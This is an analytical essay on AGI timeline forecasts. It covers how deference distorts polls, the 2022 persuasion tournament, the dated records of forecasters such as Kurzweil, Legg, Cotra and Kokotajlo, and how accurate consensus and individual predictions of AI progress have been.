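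Anyone could respond, so the survey doesn't show how common deference is among AI researchers or even among these sites' users. The number of "Myself" answers may also be too high, because people like to think they have their own view. One reader admitted that hearing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had strongly shaped what felt like a personal opinion. But the survey does confirm that a few people had a lot of influence.

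Those names aren't independent of one another either. Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had published a model in 2020 that estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when someone could afford it. The model based its estimates of computation on comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities. Clarke grouped Cotra with Karnofsky, Christiano and the model itself because their views relied on similar assumptions, so any agreement among the three people is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

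After a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put some superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. With those inputs, the model gave about a 20% chance that the computation needed for transformative AI would be attainable by 2050, almost exactly the superforecasters' own probability of AGI by then. The two figures don't independently confirm each other, because the institute kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation would be needed, and much of the result still depended on those estimates.

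Suppose ten people answer a poll on AI timelines. One has built her own model, which gives 2050, and six others defer to her and give the same date. The remaining three independently arrive at 2070, 2080 and 2090. The poll's median is 2050, but the median of the four independent views is 2075. Because the poll counts one model seven times, it provides much less evidence than ten independent forecasts would.

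Suppose the modeller then moves her date from 2050 to 2040, as Cotra did in 2022, and her six followers move with her. The poll's median falls by ten years, while the median of the independent views stays at 2075. The fall looks like a broad change of opinion because seven people in ten have revised their forecasts. Surveying the same people twice would rule out a change in the sample but wouldn't reveal the problem, because all seven did change their minds.

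Borrowed opinions can still be right. A commenter on Clarke's post recalled asking over a dozen people in 2018 why they thought a certain AI capability was imminent. They said that smart people they trusted had told them so, and the claim traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The capability arrived about a year later. They had good reason to trust Hassabis, but anyone who treated their views as independent forecasts would have been much too confident.

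Deference is also hard to notice in oneself. Another commenter pointed out that people may think a technical argument has persuaded them when they have just trusted the person making it. They usually haven't heard the counterarguments, and they may have met the speaker only because they sought out someone with strong views on AI.

Clarke recommends that people say where their dates come from. Some forecasters go further and publish something close to their independent impression, so that readers can factor in other people's views themselves without counting anyone's twice. In *broad timelines*, an EA Forum discussion, one forecaster says they do this to avoid "deference cascades", and adds that taking others' views into account would make the forecast a bit wider and its median later.

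### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

If social influence were enough to make people converge, they should converge when paid to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to testing this. Over four months in 2022, 169 participants forecast threats to humanity's survival and related developments, including AGI. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Convergence Analysis counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

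Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally considered another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants a reason to share anything important they knew, which removes one obstacle to the kind of agreement Aumann described.

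The institute's own report on the tournament described large disagreements and minimal convergence between the two groups, and Hadshar notes that they differed most on AI. The table gives their final median forecasts. For the probabilities, AGI counts as having arrived when the philosopher Nick Bostrom says it exists. The last row is about a system that passes four tests, including a long conversation test and learning a difficult video game quickly.

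| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% |
| Median year for a system that passes four tests | 2060 | 2046 |

Only about 30 of the superforecasters and 12 to 15 of the experts answered these questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A follow-up survey soon afterwards had far more respondents and used a stricter definition of AGI. In that survey, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and experts gave it 25%, still about twice as high.

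Participants considered other people's dates. One team wrote that the forecasts of Cotra, Ray Kurzweil and Metaculus were among the stronger arguments for an early date, and that it might be wise to defer to them somewhat. The team's notes also combined Cotra's recent revision, Metaculus's falling median and the AI Impacts survey into one argument, though all three may have been reactions to the same few AI models. These appeals to other forecasts did not close the gap.

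The same team also recorded why its members disagreed. Those who expected AGI soon extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while the others recalled about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had overlooked difficulties. Both sides already knew about the models and the failed predictions, so sharing this information couldn't settle much. They disagreed about which was the better guide to the future, which is close to having different priors. Sarma and colleagues observe that outside the tournament, too, people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

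The tournament doesn't show that social influence is weak for everyone. Superforecasters and specialists in catastrophic risk are used to defending their opinions. Someone who has never thought about AGI and hears a date from a respected colleague has no opinion to defend and is much more likely to adopt it. Copying could therefore have a large effect on newcomers' forecasts but very little on those of people who have already worked out their own.

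The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters' median date was then 14 years later than the experts'. By spring 2026, on the institute's LEAP panel, it was three years earlier than the experts'. The comparison is rough because the questions and many of the participants differ. But among panelists who answered twice about AI's impact by 2040, the gap between the two groups also narrowed, by roughly half in nine months. The more likely explanation is that by 2026 both groups had seen AI systems do things that neither could have shown the other in 2022. The panelists could instead have copied one another, but tournament participants had four months and a financial incentive to do the same, and they barely changed their forecasts.

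## What happened when named forecasters and the consensus drew together or apart?

Groups of forecasters rarely explain why their date moved, but some well-known individuals do. Their records help to show whether a forecaster who ended up near the consensus, or far from it, had good reasons for being there. Five checks are useful:

1. Is there a dated record of the forecast, or only the forecaster's memory of it?
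2. Do the forecaster's date and the consensus date refer to the same event?
3. Did the evidence appear before the date moved?
4. What reasons did the forecaster give at the time, and did they hold up?
5. Did the forecaster correctly predict results along the way?

The fifth check is the most valuable, because AGI can arrive only once, while a forecaster can make dozens of predictions about earlier results.

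### Ray Kurzweil and 2029

Kurzweil's forecast is well documented in dated sources. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he wrote that by 2029 computers would routinely pass apparently valid forms of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell whether they are talking to a person or a machine. In 2002 he made a public $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept that date and added 2045 for the "singularity", when he expects machine intelligence to exceed ours so greatly that it transforms human life. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both years.

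Kurzweil now usually gives 2029 as his date for AGI, a broader event than the test he bet on. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he gives that date for AGI and says it is "starting to look like a conservative view". Whether the consensus has moved to his date depends on the event and on whose consensus one uses.

The closest match to Kurzweil's bet is Metaculus's general AI question, which has a median of November 2030. A two-hour conversation is only one of the question's four tests, so users' date for that test alone should be no later than that. This consensus has roughly reached Kurzweil's date, and the median for weakly general AI, September 2027, is already earlier. The AI researchers' date for HLMI, 2042, is 13 years after his, and their date for FAOL is 69 years after that. LEAP's experts and superforecasters give dates about two decades later than his, even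 when they assume AGI will arrive this century.

Ray Kurzweil's reasoning was partly right. He got to 2029 by extending a long trend in how much computation a dollar buys, and today's language models would have been impossible without cheap computation. But he expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this as the main difference between their views, according to organism.earth's transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* The systems that changed researchers' minds after 2022 learned from enormous quantities of text instead.

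Kurzweil's intermediate predictions are hard to score. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he judged 89 of the 108 predictions in his 1999 book "entirely correct" by the end of 2009 and another 13 "essentially correct". Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, by his business partner Peter Diamandis, credits him with 86% accuracy. That figure also comes from Kurzweil's own scoring, but covers predictions from several books.

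Outsiders have been less generous about his predictions for 2019. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) points out that he expected life expectancy to exceed 100 by then, but the American figure was 78.9 years. Because this is a critic's selection of failures, it can't be used to calculate a success rate. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) had a group of people rate the predictions, but they often disagreed. They disagreed most about whether computation was so widespread that lacking a computer was rarely a problem for a student. More than 46% couldn't decide whether a prediction about the brain's specialised regions had come true.

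*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* also raises the suggestion that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019, so that he is right about what will happen but wrong about when. If his predictions typically come true ten years late, human-level AI should arrive in about 2039, much closer to the researchers' 2042 than to his own forecast of 2029.

### Did experts in 2000 say a hundred years?

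Kurzweil often recalls how few experts once shared his forecast. In the version reproduced in LifeArchitect.ai's *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, Stanford organised a conference in 2000 because of his prediction, and several hundred AI experts came. About 80% agreed that AGI would arrive but thought it would take a hundred years. In the version he told BBC Science Focus, 1,000 people attended.

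He almost certainly means "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", a symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised at Stanford on 1 April 2000. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an attendee's report, puts the crowd at 700 to 800. But they weren't all AI experts. The announcement, which Zero Powers (2000) passed on in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*, invited the public to attend free.

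Like Kurzweil, Moravec expected fast progress. He told the audience that his own forecast covered "thirty, forty years even", and that the other speakers had been talking about much the same time scale. Another attendee, in *Hofstadter Symposium*, recalled a debate in which Kurzweil and Moravec argued for rapid development and the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza argued for slow. Holland thought that machine intelligence would come eventually but not by 2100, according to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, so at least one prominent expert was even more sceptical than Kurzweil remembers.

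The attendees' reports don't mention a vote on dates, though one audience member wrote down the rough results of a show of hands on whether nanotechnology favours attack or defence. The notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000) cover the day speaker by speaker and don't mention a poll on AI either. Someone may still have taken one, but even a careful count would have been a poor measure of expert opinion, because Hofstadter had deliberately invited speakers sympathetic to the idea of machine intelligence and the audience had chosen to come.

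Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* describes a one-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University that same year, where a different group of experts, "mostly true believers," gave a much earlier date. They expected computers to match or surpass human reasoning in about 50 years. Kurzweil was probably right that most experts in 2000 thought 2029 far too early, but the records don't support his claim that 80% of them said a hundred years.

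### Shane Legg and 2028

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has held a similar date for nearly as long. AIgazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* describes a chart he published in 2009 that put the most likely year for AGI at about 2025 and the mean at about 2028. He left those numbers unchanged on his blog at the end of 2011. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* reports that he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

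Legg's record is better than Kurzweil's in that he published a whole probability distribution, a lognormal that rises fairly steeply and has a long tail of late dates. Reconstructing it from the 2011 mean and most likely year gives a median of about 2027 and roughly a 40% chance that human-level AGI would exist by the end of 2025. If AGI hadn't arrived by then and he had learned nothing else, his median should have moved to about 2030. He stayed at 2028, which implied that either he found progress encouraging or he now had an easier target in mind.

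In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg's 2028 date is for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would include feats like devising new scientific theories, three to six years later. His forecast hasn't changed if "human-level" in 2011 meant something close to minimal AGI, but if it meant full AGI, his date has slipped to between 2031 and 2034.

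Kurzweil and Legg are not independent forecasters. Legg told Patel that he formed his beliefs after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He found its argument about computing power convincing, and although he has since added a good deal of his own thinking, their dates agree partly because both rely on that argument.

### Someone always matches

Kurzweil and Legg also look impressive because we know in hindsight whose forecasts to check. If forty forecasters each name a different year from 2021 to 2060, one of them will match any consensus year in that range, even if all forty are guessing. A match alone is therefore weak evidence of skill.

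Suppose that 39 of the forty pick a year at random, while the other has real skill and lands within two years of the right answer half the time. Each guesser has about a one-in-eight chance of getting that close. On average, about five guessers will succeed, compared with half a skilled forecaster, so a person who gets that close has only a 9% chance of being the skilled one. Now suppose that all forty also answered three yes-or-no questions about earlier results. The guessers have a 50% chance of getting each one right, and the skilled forecaster has a 90% chance. Among people who pass all three and also get close on the date, the chance of having found the skilled one rises to 37%. (This is generous to anyone who has only matched the consensus, because the consensus may be wrong.)

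Matching the consensus is even easier when the consensus moves. The researchers' median forecast for HLMI fell from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Someone who had always said 2055 could have claimed vindication at some point between the surveys, but by the second one their forecast would have been eight years later than the median.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists several forecasts based on the computing power of the brain. Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s, and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. The same family of methods produced dates forty years apart. Moravec's 2040 is the nearest to researchers' current median, yet he is much less famous for it than Kurzweil is for 2029. If the consensus settles near 2029,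 people will remember Kurzweil, and if it settles near 2050, they may rediscover Cotra's original report.

Many forecasters also leave no public record of their forecasts under their own names. For a 2018 book of interviews, Martin Ford asked leading figures in AI for a date. Five declined to guess, and 16 of the 18 who answered did so anonymously. The two who agreed to be named gave the earliest and latest dates, Kurzweil with 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks with 2200. Anyone who later looks for a forecaster who was right all along can choose only among people willing to be quoted, who in this group gave the two most extreme dates.

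### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton and Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, are known for changing their minds about AI timelines. In May 2023 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". A few days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence".

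Hinton's old forecast of 30 to 50 years, counted from 2022, gives 2052 to 2072, which agreed with that year's survey median of 2060 for HLMI. His new range of 2028 to 2043 was earlier than the 2047 date researchers gave later in 2023, but their 2024 date of 2042 falls just inside it. The researchers' forecast moved toward Hinton's after he changed his, although a 15-year range is much easier to match than a single year.

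Before Hinton changed his forecast in 2023, he had seen GPT-4 and a Google language model that could explain why jokes were funny. He also noted that language models have far fewer connections than a human brain but know far more facts, which suggested to him that their way of learning might be better than ours. He added that many copies of a model can learn different things and then share what they have learned, which people can't do. The argument about copies would have been just as good ten years earlier, so it better explains why he came to think such systems could surpass us than why he changed his forecast in 2023.

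Geoffrey Hinton's record on intermediate results is mixed. He was right to believe in neural networks for decades when most of the field didn't. But in 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do their job better within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals were still short of radiologists.

Bengio's account is similar. In April 2023 he explained that he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models because of an "unexpected acceleration", and that he probably wouldn't have signed it a year earlier. He said machines could now hold a conversation and pass for human. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or even centuries away, might be only a few years or decades away. Both estimates include "decades", so his statement shows that his timeline shortened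 but gives little indication of how much.

Both men described their earlier dates after they had abandoned them, which makes the first check harder to pass. They had little reason to exaggerate, though, because the story makes them look mistaken. They are also a selected pair. Yann LeCun, who shared their award, saw the same models and kept arguing that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so the evidence alone evidently didn't force anyone to revise their forecast.

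Some researchers probably changed their forecasts because Hinton had changed his. His announcement was international news about five months before the 2023 survey. But respondents forecast some milestones much earlier than before and barely changed their forecasts for others, which is hard to explain if they were only copying a famous colleague's general view.

### Ajeya Cotra

Cotra wrote down her reasons in more detail than almost anyone else. In August 2022 she moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. This tripled the odds, as the finished project did in the earlier example of Bayes' rule.

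Part of that factor came from a change in what Cotra was forecasting, not from new evidence. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a lower bar. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because that would speed up progress and the rest would soon follow. Lowering the bar makes a forecast earlier even if the forecaster's view of the pace of progress hasn't changed. Cotra also concluded that AI might not need expensive training on long tasks, and she noted that some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected. In the other direction, she had seen less commercial use of language models than she had expected.

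Cotra's critics suspect that social pressure influenced her change of forecast. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten complains that forecasters may alter their dates to make them more acceptable, but concedes that Cotra changed hers before ChatGPT appeared and the public mood shifted. That timing rules out ChatGPT as the cause, but her own circle could still have influenced her, since she wrote at the time that very short timelines had become much more common there over the previous two years.

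Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra's 2020 report predicted the AI boom and was right about most of what its critics disputed, but that its headline date no longer looks plausible. Cotra has had to keep changing her date, although she was mostly right about how AI would develop. Kurzweil, who was partly wrong about that, owes his reputation to a date that people now take seriously.

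She has also made short-range predictions that anyone can check. In December 2024 she predicted various AI results for the end of 2025. She overestimated almost every benchmark score but badly underestimated revenue, Planned Obsolescence, her blog, reports. She had expected three leading companies' combined annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. (The starting figure she had been given may have been too low, which would make the miss smaller.)

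In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that she already thought that forecast was much too low. A model released in February had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 66 hours, and she now guessed more than 100 hours by December. She was too optimistic about benchmarks one year and too pessimistic the next, which is better than erring in the same direction every time.

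Her most striking forecast, however, ended up about where it started. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would be able to take over nearly all AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters, including some who generally expect AI sooner than she does, told her this seemed high. After the February result, she wrote that 10% felt about right again. The new evidence had raised her estimate about as much as the other forecasters' opinions had lowered it.

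### Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland, a leading member of the Samotsvety forecasting team, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates they gave for AGI over several years. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

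| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

The first two dates in Kokotajlo's record are guesses at his median, based on his probabilities for 2040. His November 2023 forecast of 2027 was for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, whereas the 2026 figures are for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

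In 2021 the two men's forecasts were 31 years apart. By April 2025 they were three years apart, almost entirely because Lifland had moved. He cited progress on mathematics and general-knowledge tests that he had underestimated, probably GPT-4, and later a test of AI's research engineering. But he attributed his move from 2038 to 2035 partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's views because he thought people who expect AI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. Few forecasters are this frank about their reasons, and without his notes the whole 29-year move would look like a response to evidence.

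Kokotajlo's date and the researchers' consensus also drew closer, and for part of that time both moved. In 2022 the researchers' median was 31 years after his date of 2029. By January 2026 it was only about 11 years after his latest date, because the median had shifted earlier by 18 years and his date had shifted later by nearly two.

Newspapers exaggerated how much Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines after *AI 2027*. Several articles compared the year in the title, which was roughly their most likely single year rather than their median, with medians from the following winter. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Events were running somewhat behind the scenario, and the two had corrected errors in their model. Other forecasters drew similar conclusions from the evidence of 2025.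 Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated that if the length of task AI could do kept doubling every 170 days, reliable performance on month-long tasks was still four years away. Kokotajlo discussed that view with its author, Ryan Greenblatt, and moved his forecast to the end of 2029.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their forecasts for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up the fast trend, so the two forecasters now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. At that pace, the four years in Greenblatt's calculation would shrink to just under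 three.

Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to manage with 80% reliability, from those that take a person three years to those that take one, because a new model had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new pace. On a simple extrapolation, about a third of the change in his forecast came from this judgement about how much ability is enough, and the rest came from the trend. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was coming soon, though they noted that many other researchers disagreed.

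In a later update from the AI Futures Project, deference had the opposite effect and made a forecast later. In a simplified version of the project's new method, AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, and an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The method doubles the speed-up minus one, which must therefore grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling every three and a half months, for a total of 15 months. Kokotajlo used five months per doubling, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought that progress was slower, and this gives 21 months. Deferring to them therefore made his forecast up to six months later.

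In the same update, three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is only a modest reason, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed what they already believed. They also said that their dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of them hadn't assumed this before, so the new dates are not exactly comparable with the old ones.

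Metaculus users moved in the same direction as Kokotajlo for most of this period. Their median for general AI rose by two years in the year to February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, and later fell. But the two forecasts can easily diverge, because general AI on Metaculus must build a model car, while an automated coder needs no robotic hands. The separate question about weakly general AI requires a system to pass a conversation test and learn an old video game from limited play, neither of which would help an AI company replace its programmers. If no developer attempts those tests, the date for weakly general AI can move later each year while the date for an automated coder gets earlier, without either group of forecasters having made a mistake.

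## When should an individual's forecast be preferred to the consensus?

For years, Kurzweil and Kokotajlo both predicted much earlier dates for HLMI than the researchers' median. The natural way to choose between their forecasts and the consensus is by accuracy. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI before AGI arrives, but forecasters have also answered many smaller questions about AI, and some of their answers can now be checked.

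### How accurate is the consensus?

The oldest test comes from the 2016 ESPAI survey, in which researchers predicted when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing simple Python programs. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) checked their predictions six and a half years later. Levermore judged that AI could do ten of the tasks and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Some of his judgements were close calls, and AI companies may have kept results to themselves, so he gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the true number of tasks AI could do.

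The individual probabilities in his table also look reasonable. AI could do none of the four tasks that the researchers had given a chance below 10%, six of the 20 they had given between 10% and 49%, and three of the seven they had given between 50% and 89%. It could also do the only task they had given a chance above 90%, which was winning the World Series of Poker.

Levermore gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 (0.19 in another version of his post). Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The researchers' score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26 or 0.27) or to be achieved 1.5 times as soon (between 0.27 and 0.29). So they had the overall pace about right.

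They knew less about which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled their dates among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the order they gave was better than chance. But a forecaster who ignored all differences between the tasks, and gave each one a 28% chance (nine in 32), would have scored 0.22, nearly as well as the researchers. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics. (Levermore rounded most of their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which probably makes their score a little worse than they deserve.)

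The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts from the 2022 persuasion tournament. It covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have answers so far, on subjects from AI benchmarks to nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups. The median of everyone's forecasts, however, beat a typical participant by about one standard deviation. If the participants' scores followed a bell curve, anyone who adopted the median would have done better than about five participants in six.

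Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast didn't beat the trend rule either. Such rules do well on unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions concerned, but the result is still disappointing given that participants spent months on their forecasts.

Taking the median of the AI forecasts did little to reduce error, because almost all the forecasters were wrong in the same direction. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

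| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so the four failures are not independent. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

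LEAP's panelists have also underestimated AI so far. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The apparent error of about five years is based on a test of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, the forecast for 2026 amounted to two, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

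The panel's forecast for METR's benchmark is harder to excuse. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was a task length of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability, but the record had reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. Their forecast would be right only if the record rose by just 18 minutes in the rest of the year. It implied that task length would double about every seven months. Kokotajlo and Lifland were using a doubling time of four months at the time, which would have given more than six hours by December.

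### How accurate are individuals?

People who expect AI soon have mostly made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027* gave many figures that could be checked later, and the AI Futures Project's follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), concluded that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion some months later than predicted. Its revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

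The authors' grade of 65% is an average by category, which they used because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Giving each prediction equal weight produces 75%. When they regraded the scenario in August 2026, they put the pace at 70–90%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses 75% as a summary. The rise can't all be attributed to faster progress, because they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. At 75% of the predicted pace, everything takes a third longer, so a development they expected to take two years would take two years and eight months. The authors have an interest in grading themselves kindly, but they published the spreadsheet, so a third party can redo the calculations.

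Kokotajlo had already made predictions about the next five years in a 2021 essay. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got almost everything right, with some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when he had predicted mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, when he had predicted 2025. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen. The blog's author worked on *AI 2027* too, so this assessment isn't independent. The record is still unusually good, though it can't be given a Brier score because the essay was a story without probabilities.

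In January 2026, Cotra named five tasks that she gave AI an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and five harder ones that she gave 20%. She scored them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had already completed two of the easier tasks (finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad) and had probably completed a third, writing a simple visual novel. It had clearly not completed four of the harder ones, including organising a wedding for 100 guests. On the fifth, writing a publishable mathematics paper, she thought AI had managed the mathematics but perhaps not the writing. She estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

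Cotra's forecasts and *AI 2027* are careful work, but the public also hears many less careful predictions, some of which are collected in *2025 in AI predictions*. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. The review judges Musk's prediction mostly false and the other two false. It would be unfair to treat these forecasters as typical, but someone who picks a forecaster for being bold and famous is likely to end up with one like them.

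The best comparison of individuals on the same questions is a survey that AI Digest ran at the end of 2024 and start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the 421 people who took part. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the researchers in ESPAI.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
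|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

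The median forecast did well on benchmarks, but it missed revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern more than threefold. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer on the benchmarks, compared with only 58% for revenue.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly because errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored far higher than any earlier model. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

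In their consensus forecasts, researchers and superforecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress, while some of the best-known individual forecasters have overestimated it. A reader can't simply choose the type of forecaster with the smaller errors, because the two types mostly answered different questions.

Studies in other fields don't show a clear winner either. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* looked for research directly comparing skilled generalists with specialists and found surprisingly little. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The review also corrects the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure comes from the best method of combining the forecasters' answers, so it is evidence for a good consensus rather than for any one forecaster.

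A small group of forecasters with good records may be a better choice than either one person or everybody. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers a Metaculus contest between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs, or bots. A team of the ten best bots came within 0.26 points per question of the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind. An organiser selecting ten people in the same way should use their results on other questions, because otherwise the selection will depend on luck.

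### Does short-range accuracy carry over to arrival dates?

All these questions had answers within a few years. They help us judge AGI forecasts only if people who are good at forecasting the near future are also good at forecasting the distant future, and there is little evidence for that.

Superforecasters and experts in the tournament were equally accurate on the 38 settled questions, yet their median dates for advanced AI were 14 years apart, so short-range accuracy is no reason to prefer one date to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not systematically more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

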